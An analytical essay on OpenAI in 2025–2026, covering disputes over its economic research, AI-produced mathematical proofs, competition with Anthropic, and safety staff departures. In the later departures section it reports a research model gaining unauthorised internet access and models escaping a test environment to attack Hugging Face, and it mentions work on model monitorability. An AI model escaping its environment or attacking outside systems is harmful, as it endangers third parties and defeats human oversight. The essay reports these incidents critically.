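In an internal farewell message in September 2025, Cunningham wrote that the economic research team felt a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". The public learned of the message in December, when Wired published *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Wired had four unnamed sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more cautious about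 publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred good news. eWeek reported that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

A tension is a less serious allegation than a buried finding, and Wired got even Cunningham's own words secondhand. eWeek's account of the story doesn't identify any paper that executives blocked or rewrote, so outsiders can't check the charge against a particular case.

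### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that Wired saw. He wrote that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that people expected the company to "take agency for the outcomes" because it had put AI into the world. This presumably means working on solutions as well as describing problems.

This principle could lead to very different decisions. Suppose an economist finds that AI will probably eliminate many call-centre jobs within three years. OpenAI might publish the estimate with a plan for retraining, or it might hold the estimate back until it has a plan. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, the estimate might not be published until after the jobs are gone.

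OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. He said the team studied possible disruptions as well as benefits. The team has published a lot since then, but a growing team can still publish on a narrower range of subjects.

### Economists in a global affairs department

The economists' position in the company also makes critics suspicious. Until October 2024 they belonged to the AGI Readiness team led by Miles Brundage, who complained when he left that it had become hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. OpenAI disbanded that team (Fortune, 2024), and the economists moved under Chatterji.

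Chatterji's team reportedly works under Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose department makes OpenAI's case to governments. Lehane is a lawyer who served in the Clinton White House, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Hires Former White House Official as Its Chief Economist*. An economist who wanted to forecast heavy job losses would therefore work for an executive who had to explain the forecast to politicians. Lehane wouldn't need to forbid any subject, because economists can work out which ones he will welcome.

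OpenAI has openly linked its economic research to its policy and product work. OpenAI (2024) announced Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs" and gave him two jobs, to study AI's economic effects and to make sure its benefits were widely distributed. The company later chose to house a joint project on productivity and jobs with outside economists in its Washington workshop, which it also planned to use for training and product demonstrations. In a job advertisement, OpenAI asks its economists for academic papers and for takeaways that the policy and product teams can apply.

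Many good economists work for institutions with their own interests, including finance ministries and central banks. Their independence depends largely on who can stop a paper. OpenAI's economists list layoffs among their research subjects in *The “How” and “Why”*, a post about how they choose what to study, but they don't explain who approves a finished paper.

### Publications before the dispute became public

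OpenAI's interest in the subject predates Chatterji's team. In March 2022 it published *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models*, in which its researchers invited outsiders to help study those impacts. A year later, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere published *GPTs are GPTs*, an estimate of how much American work language models could affect. They counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it took. About 80% of workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had more than half, according to a summary by the think tank Brookings.

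Exposure is different from job loss, because a worker who finishes half her tasks faster may keep her job and spend more time on the others. But the numbers were large and could easily alarm people, and OpenAI's researchers published them anyway.

Cunningham's best-known paper at OpenAI came out in the month he left. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined use of the consumer version from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated system sorted a sample of 1.5 million conversations by subject and purpose. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small part. Co-author Zoë Hitzig later resigned over advertising in ChatGPT.

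Some of this was inconvenient for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT as a productivity tool, since most people were using it for other things. But records of conversations can't show whether anybody lost a job. If a small firm stops paying a translator and uses ChatGPT instead, the data contain only the firm's messages, which look like valuable use. The press still presented the study as reassuring, as in Nextgov's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), for which Chatterji said that the paper could be useful to elected officials. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI wrote that growing adoption underscored its belief that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", a political position that no classification of conversations could support or refute.

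Another OpenAI paper from that autumn does not fit the critics' description well. GDPval compared AI models on professional work with people from 44 occupations who had 14 years' experience on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models. Human raters preferred its work to the professional's in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. OpenAI thus published a result that favored a competitor, along with evidence that could worry millions of office workers, although the same evidence advertises what AI can do.

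OpenAI's December 2025 survey of business users is closer to what the critics had in mind. It reported that AI saved people 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI presented this as a benefit, but at 40 minutes each, a team of 12 saves eight hours a day, roughly one person's working day. An employer with plenty of extra work will use that time to do more, while one without it may decide that 11 people are enough.

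### The April 2026 report on jobs at risk

OpenAI's economists came closest to addressing job losses in a paper published four months after Wired's article. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, into four groups. It grouped them by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the job still needed a person for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether lower prices would attract enough new demand to keep the workers busy.

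| Group | Share of jobs | Work time AI could affect | Work time on tasks where people already use ChatGPT | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

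The first group contains about 27 million jobs. The second contains about 36 million, and Richmond wrote that employment in them may decline. Together the two groups account for 42% of American jobs, and a company determined to keep quiet about job losses would not have published such a report. Richmond added that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts".

Demand strongly affects how many people work in an occupation exposed to AI. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. If customers then buy 5% more, the work requires 5.5% fewer people (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). If they buy 15% more, it requires 3.5% more people (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035).

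Richmond had no good measurements of this response for most occupations, and so used OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models to estimate it and to classify which jobs need a person. Richmond found the demand estimates largely consistent with the few published ones available, but called them rough indicators. Small errors in them can reverse a forecast. An occupation predicted to grow by nearly 2% if customers buy 13% more would shrink by nearly 2% if they bought only 9% more.

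Richmond compared the framework with real use of ChatGPT, but that comparison can't correct such errors. People used ChatGPT almost as much for the work of occupations that could grow as for that of occupations at highest risk, so the difference between the two groups rests mainly on the model's judgments about demand and the need for people.

The unemployment figures look reassuring for AI companies, since unemployment rose most in the jobs that AI affects least. But Richmond assigned unemployed people to their most recent occupation, and graduates who have never had a job don't have one. A Stanford study found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Richmond's table could miss much of a decline like that.

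### From the report to the public message

OpenAI published its summary of the report, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), on its website under "Global Affairs". In the summary, OpenAI omits Richmond's statement that 24% of jobs "may see declining employment". It describes those jobs as "likely to reorganize rather than disappear" and says AI might reduce the labour needed "for some activities". But OpenAI also warns more clearly than in the report that harm may appear first in hiring, wages and entry-level openings rather than in layoffs.

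Chatterji's preface to the report mixes research with the company's interests more openly. He listed ways OpenAI was helping people prepare for the transition, including sharing data, publishing its policy proposals, and continuing to develop and deploy more advanced models. Deploying more advanced models is an odd way to prepare people for disruption that those models may cause. Cunningham's phrase about an advocacy arm fits this passage better than it fits Richmond's analysis.

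The news coverage was mild. OpenAI showed the findings first to Axios, which published *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* paraphrased Chatterji as telling a European Central Bank conference on 30 June that jobs data contradicted the common fear of AI unemployment. If the paraphrase is fair, he went beyond his own team's evidence. Richmond had written that it remained difficult to link AI to the overall labour market, and OpenAI had said in its summary that the unemployment figures did not prove AI was having no effect.

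### Broader jobs and bigger projects

The team's other large studies in 2026 examined how people's work was changing. Chin and Richmond's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific work messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. The study drew on more than 800,000 messages from American business users, according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026). Chin and Richmond suggested that AI may be broadening people's roles, but cautioned that they couldn't distinguish new work from duties people already had. OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), reported that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI.

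If a salesperson designs her own brochure with ChatGPT, her job becomes broader, but the designer who used to make the brochure loses that work. The salesperson's messages show only the first change, and the title of the July report, which is about AI "expanding what people do at work", also describes only that change.

For the November part of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series, the economists studied Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. OpenAI's summary emphasised the larger budgets of projects that involve AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of comparable projects, but their advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly contracts for AI projects also involved about 41% more hours. The rates and hours come from different samples, but as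 an illustration, working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would raise total pay by 43%, nearly all of it from the extra hours.

An earlier study covered freelancers in the occupations AI could affect most. After new AI tools came out in 2022, their number of contracts fell by 2% and their earnings by 5%, Brookings reported. Both studies could be right, since AI projects can have generous budgets while other freelancers lose clients. Comparing AI projects with other projects can't show how many clients the other freelancers lost.

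OpenAI has also made some independent work easier. In June 2026 it started the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists, and promised to support rigorous external research (OpenAI, 2026). In October it released data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, alongside *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026). Anybody can now compare ChatGPT use with, for example, local employment figures and publish the result without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI has more control over the Exchange because it selects the researchers. The Exchange's value as a check on the company depends on whether those researchers can publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

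### Anthropic's opposite message

Anthropic's leaders have been much gloomier in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 of "unusually painful" disruption, according to Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Anthropic also benefits from warning that AI will replace office workers, because it is telling employers that its product is powerful.

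The two companies' economists disagree less than their leaders' statements suggest. Richmond cited work by Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory as further evidence that people use AI for far less than it could do. Anthropic's economists have also modelled several possible futures for employment without assigning them probabilities, so they too have not made a forecast. Researchers at both companies can apparently publish sober descriptions of the present. The companies differ most in their predictions, which are hard to settle with data and which an employer's interests can influence more easily.

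### What a list of publications can reveal

At METR, Cunningham works on measuring AI systems' abilities and on modeling how AI might speed up its own development. In July and August 2026 he wrote or co-wrote three pieces for METR's *Notes*, on the economics of AI self-improvement, measures of what AI agents can do, and whether language models have accelerated discoveries. These subjects are not closely related to job losses, so they reveal little about what he had wanted to publish at OpenAI.

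OpenAI's publications rule out a complete ban on the subject, at least from April 2026. They are poor evidence about 2025, when Cunningham worked there. The bad publicity in December may have made it easier for Richmond to publish the report, and Richmond may have been working on it long before.

Selective publication is hard to detect from the published papers alone. A team could finish 12 studies, six reassuring and six worrying, and publish all the reassuring ones but only two of the others. A second team could finish eight, six reassuring and two worrying, and publish them all. Both teams would have eight published papers, three-quarters of them reassuring. If economists at the first team learn to avoid worrying subjects, there may be no unpublished drafts to find.

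The better evidence would be inside OpenAI, in the list of studies the team proposed, the reasons for dropping some of them, and the changes executives requested to drafts. Cunningham's full farewell message might also show whether he was objecting to particular decisions or to a general atmosphere. A simpler remedy for future work would be for OpenAI to register each study publicly before its economists know the results, as medical researchers already do for clinical trials. Outsiders could then at least see when a registered study was not published.

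## What OpenAI's research produced after February 2026

In mathematics, OpenAI's discoveries became more frequent and more important after February 2026, the opposite of what would be expected if putting language models first had damaged its research. On 20 February OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a model's attempts at all ten problems in the challenge that had impressed Pachocki. Within eight months, OpenAI's models had settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

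### Three open problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does a little better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it much. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. When *n* is large enough, this is more pairs than the grids give. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

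A general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a proof-search system around it. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues checked the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Outside mathematicians then checked it too.

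The model used tools from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew well. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts also thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have taught mathematicians more than the counterexample did.

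That reservation is harder to apply to the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in a release of 6 October covering 372 open problems. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point in a network gets one of a fixed set of colours, and a rule on each link sets which colour at one end goes with which colour at the other. If a perfect colouring exists, a computer can find it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the rules. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that slightly imperfect puzzles are far harder. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, as the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* explains.

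The result matters because many practical problems have no efficient exact solution, so people use approximations. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, a post on his blog about theoretical computer science, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but hardly any human understood it at the time.

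The same release included a proof that L = BPL, a statement about computing with very little memory. A program looking for a way through a maze can wander at random and remember only where it is, which takes about 20 bits for a maze with a million junctions. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory on this scale and no random choices, and BPL is the class it can solve if it may also make random choices and occasionally be wrong. OpenAI proved that the two classes are identical, so random choices don't let such a program solve any more problems. Aaronson wrote that nobody had seriously doubted this, but a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

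In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI credited the October results to an "internal frontier model". The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive consumer version of the chatbot. Dent (2026) reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI was again using a general reasoning model, with little added specifically for mathematics.

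According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates covered 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level.

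### Physics calculations

Outside researchers found similar strength in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The researchers gave each AI agent a problem without hints and compared its final answer with the specialist's.

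| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost $116 in total, less than half of what Opus cost. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions. No model solved the one problem Astra missed, which required finding an equation that produces a given curve.

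Each agent took the test only once. With web search, Astra solved every problem Opus did and three more. If the two were equally good, the chance that Astra would be the one to solve all three problems on which they differed is one in eight. Without web search, they tied. These results put OpenAI at the front of the field but don't establish a clear lead over Anthropic.

Chandra and colleagues called these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means adapting a known technique to a new case. They knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone. In their experience, when a problem proved too hard, agents were bad at finding an easier one that was equally interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents focused on details that a human might find dull. The test didn't measure the ability to choose what to work on, which is a large part of exploratory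 research.

### The research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its target of developing an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget reported that Altman had described this target and the later one for a full researcher as the "core thrust of our research program". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman repeated the announcement at the company's developer conference on 29 September.

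OpenAI was the only judge, and its evidence was that its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, contributing code faster and running more experiments. These figures measure activity, and a researcher who runs twice as many experiments may not learn twice as much. OpenAI accepted that the pace of research as a whole would probably rise more slowly than these figures. It also reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often, which is closer to its definition.

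The physics test provides some independent support for the claim that OpenAI has something like a research intern, although it covers a different field. Astra completed nearly all the exercises in TheoPhysEval without help, and research supervisors often give similar exercises to new graduate students. So the claim is believable. An outside evaluator could test it directly by giving the system tasks that had each taken OpenAI's researchers several days. OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

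### OpenAI for Science

OpenAI broke up its science group, OpenAI for Science, shortly before most of these results appeared. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer, had started the group after moving to research. In January 2026 the company launched Prism, a web application to help scientists work with AI. Weil left on 17 April, writing that his group was "being decentralized into other research teams", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. OpenAI closed Prism and moved its team of about ten people to Codex. TechCrunch's *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* counted the science group among the company's "side quests".

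The critics can fairly cite this as a loss of breadth. A company that valued long-term research for its own sake might have kept a group devoted to science, especially since the size of the Prism team suggests the group was cheap to run. But the unit distance disproof came from researchers evaluating a general model, 33 days after Weil left. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also described a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to OpenAI's best ChatGPT models.

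Prism was a workspace for using AI, so closing it removed one application of language models but didn't affect the search for alternatives to them. Experimental scientists may have lost more than mathematicians, because a model can prove a theorem without a laboratory, while a chemist needs equipment, samples and usually a partner at the AI company who understands the work.

### Anthropic's results

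OpenAI's protected research programme did not give it a secure lead. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The two companies were also close in mathematics. OpenAI's October release had narrowed the region that could contain exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

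Three days later Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gave the stronger bound, at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) operations for an *n* × *n* table, compared with exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)) in OpenAI's.

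In August, OpenAI's lower bound for the permanent was Ω(*n*² log log *n*), barely above *n*². Under Aaronson's post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, one commenter complained that the proof merely applied a method from the 1980s and had taken a good training project from a student. Aaronson asked why, if it was so simple, the bound had been stuck at *n*² for decades. Another commenter doubted that the approach could lead to VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI had its proof less than four months later, whether or not it used the same approach.

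On 24 November OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows essentially as *n*^(9/4), and that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field.

Credit for another major result is less clear. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its agents on the problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium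 Prize problems, and the agents finished in about 88 hours. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his Codex sessions and said he got no answer to that question. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

These events show that Anthropic could match OpenAI, but they don't support the critics' remedy, because Anthropic had concentrated on even fewer things.

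### What the proofs leave open about the refused projects

Pachocki bet that improving general language models would produce systems able to do research. The proofs are strong evidence that he was right, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games paper weakens the objection that such models only recombine familiar methods. But the proofs are not evidence that the projects OpenAI refused would have failed.

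An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that one of the refused projects would have led to a major advance should still think so after seeing these theorems proved, because OpenAI's language models would have proved them either way. Nobody ran the refused experiments, so there are no results to compare with the proofs.

Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. The problems are already written down, a computer can check a finished proof, and the work needs no equipment beyond chips. Success in mathematics reveals less about how to make a model that learns on the job, which Tworek wanted, or one that understands physical objects, which the Sora team wanted.

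Producing the mathematics took little compute away from other work. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $4 million at most. Exploratory research competed for compute mainly with OpenAI's development of the model.

By a rough calculation, moving 10% of that compute to other projects would have delayed each model by about a month. This assumes that OpenAI's research compute kept growing at its 2025 rate, about 3.2-fold a year, and that a model's ability depends only on the compute behind it. With that delay, the Unique Games proof would have arrived in November instead of October.

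OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP within a day of each other, so OpenAI would have lost its share of the credit if it had been a month later. Mathematics would have lost little, though, because Anthropic had a proof anyway. Rivals can duplicate other results too. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol both proved one of them, according to a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

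This strengthens the scientific argument for variety. When several companies improve similar models, each makes fewer discoveries that the others wouldn't soon have made. An unusual project is more likely to fail, but if it succeeds, it may find something nobody else was about to discover. OpenAI's investors might still prefer the month's lead.

### A fairer comparison

The most informative comparison would be with a company that had similar compute, money and staff but spent, say, a fifth of its research compute on alternatives to language models for several years. The comparison would cover both companies' language models and any discoveries from the alternatives.

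No such company exists. Google is the closest, since it has kept developing video models and has a long record of specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Google designs its own chips and makes large profits from search advertising, so it can fund varied research more easily. If Google did better than OpenAI, its wealth could be the reason. Google's research leadership also changed in August, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has a narrower range of research than OpenAI, and start-ups such as Core Automation have far less compute.

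OpenAI could run a better test itself. Chen and Pachocki already rank about 300 projects, and those just below the funding cutoff are probably almost as promising as those just above it. The company could choose a few rejected projects from just below the cutoff by lottery, give them enough compute for a conclusive experiment, and compare their results after a year or two with those of projects that barely qualified. If the lottery projects did as well, the ranking would be a poor guide near the cutoff. OpenAI would also have to include some projects from near the bottom of the list to learn about the unfamiliar ideas that the critics care about most.

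## Whether the departures form a pattern

People who leave OpenAI sometimes explain their reasons, and their accounts matter because nobody can examine experiments the company never ran. Critics see a pattern in departures since 2024, in which staff leave because OpenAI puts products ahead of research and safety. This combines a claim about research with a claim about safety. Both compete with products for chips and staff, but they also compete with each other, and a laboratory could spend generously on exploratory research while being careless about safety.

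### 2024: a broken pledge and limits on publishing

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune (2024) noted that many of those who left that spring had held senior posts in safety, policy and governance, and found it hard to believe that the tone Altman set played no part in their leaving.

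Leike's charge is easier to assess than most because OpenAI promised his team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The two percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI had promised a fixed quantity of chips, which became a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If total compute grew at its 2025 rate of 4.5 times a year, the promised quantity would have been about 6% of the total when OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. A team with 1–2% would have had between a sixth and a third of the promised amount, assuming OpenAI meant to hand over the chips promptly. That is still a serious shortfall, but it supports Leike's complaint about safety better than his complaint about products, because the missing chips could have gone to other research.

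More safety staff left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company published.

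Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage had resigned in October 2024 and hoped to publish more freely in the nonprofit sector. OpenAI offered to support his work there, so the break was not bitter. Cunningham's complaint a year later makes restrictions on publishing a recurring grievance among people leaving OpenAI, but lifting them would not have required any chips.

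### The reasons people gave in 2026

Few of those who left after the Financial Times's February article publicly blamed the priority given to products. This table groups the main departures by the reason each person gave.

| Stated reason | Person | Job at OpenAI | Exit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist | February |
| Agreement with the Pentagon | Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics and hardware | March |
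| Safety culture | David Robinson | Led the writing of safety reports | September |
| Health | Fidji Simo | Chief executive of applications | July |
| A new venture | Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | August |
| "New directions" | Xi Yin | Theoretical physicist | November |
| None reported; a reorganisation came first | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July |
| None reported; a reorganisation came first | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | By July |
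| None reported | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | By August |

Hitzig resigned on 9 February, after two years of work on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She accepted that advertising could pay for expensive models but objected, in a New York Times essay quoted by Tech Brew (2026), that OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She feared that the company would eventually exploit what people had confided to the chatbot, despite its promise to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. She objected to a commercial decision on behalf of users and was not asking for more compute.

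Kalinowski's dispute with OpenAI was about governance and military use. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI had moved ahead with its agreement to supply the US Department of Defense.

According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, Simo told staff on 9 July that a chronic illness, postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, had worsened, and she became an adviser. Her exit was probably the most disruptive of the year for OpenAI's products, but it has no bearing on the critics' claim. Lightcap, who had worked at OpenAI since 2018, says in Forlini (2026), *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, that he believes in OpenAI "more than ever".

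As with Vallone, a polite or missing explanation doesn't show that someone left satisfied, and it isn't evidence for the critics. Bakalar left without any announcement after less than a year, and outsiders have no basis for guessing whether she objected to something, had a better offer or disliked the job.

### David Robinson and the pace of development

Robinson came closest to repeating Leike's charge. He had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

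Robinson objected in particular to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). He wanted AI companies to take the kind of precautions that nuclear power and aviation require. Chen, by contrast, had told the Financial Times that putting research into use made it more rigorous.

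OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done so very recently, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Pausing sets a company back in a close race, but this pause came after something had gone wrong, which is the sequence Robinson was criticising.

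The worst incident he cited occurred during an internal evaluation, not a product launch, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Leaving ChatGPT as it was and putting every spare chip into research would not have prevented the attack and might have made it more likely. Robinson's exit is good evidence that an experienced safety employee thought OpenAI was moving too fast, but the pressure he described came from research on more capable models as well as from products.

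### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, so they don't belong in a list of people who chose to leave. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company also said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

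The three disputed this in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account for each of them:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for the evaluator METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing at the time.
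- **Balesni** worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, that they failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

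They also denied leaking a story about new, less monitorable model designs to The Information. An outsider can't tell whose account is right without seeing the policies and messages involved. Both could be partly right if OpenAI tightened its rules during the investigation and judged earlier conduct by the new standard. The researchers believed something like this had happened. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported their warning about a "chilling" effect on their remaining colleagues.

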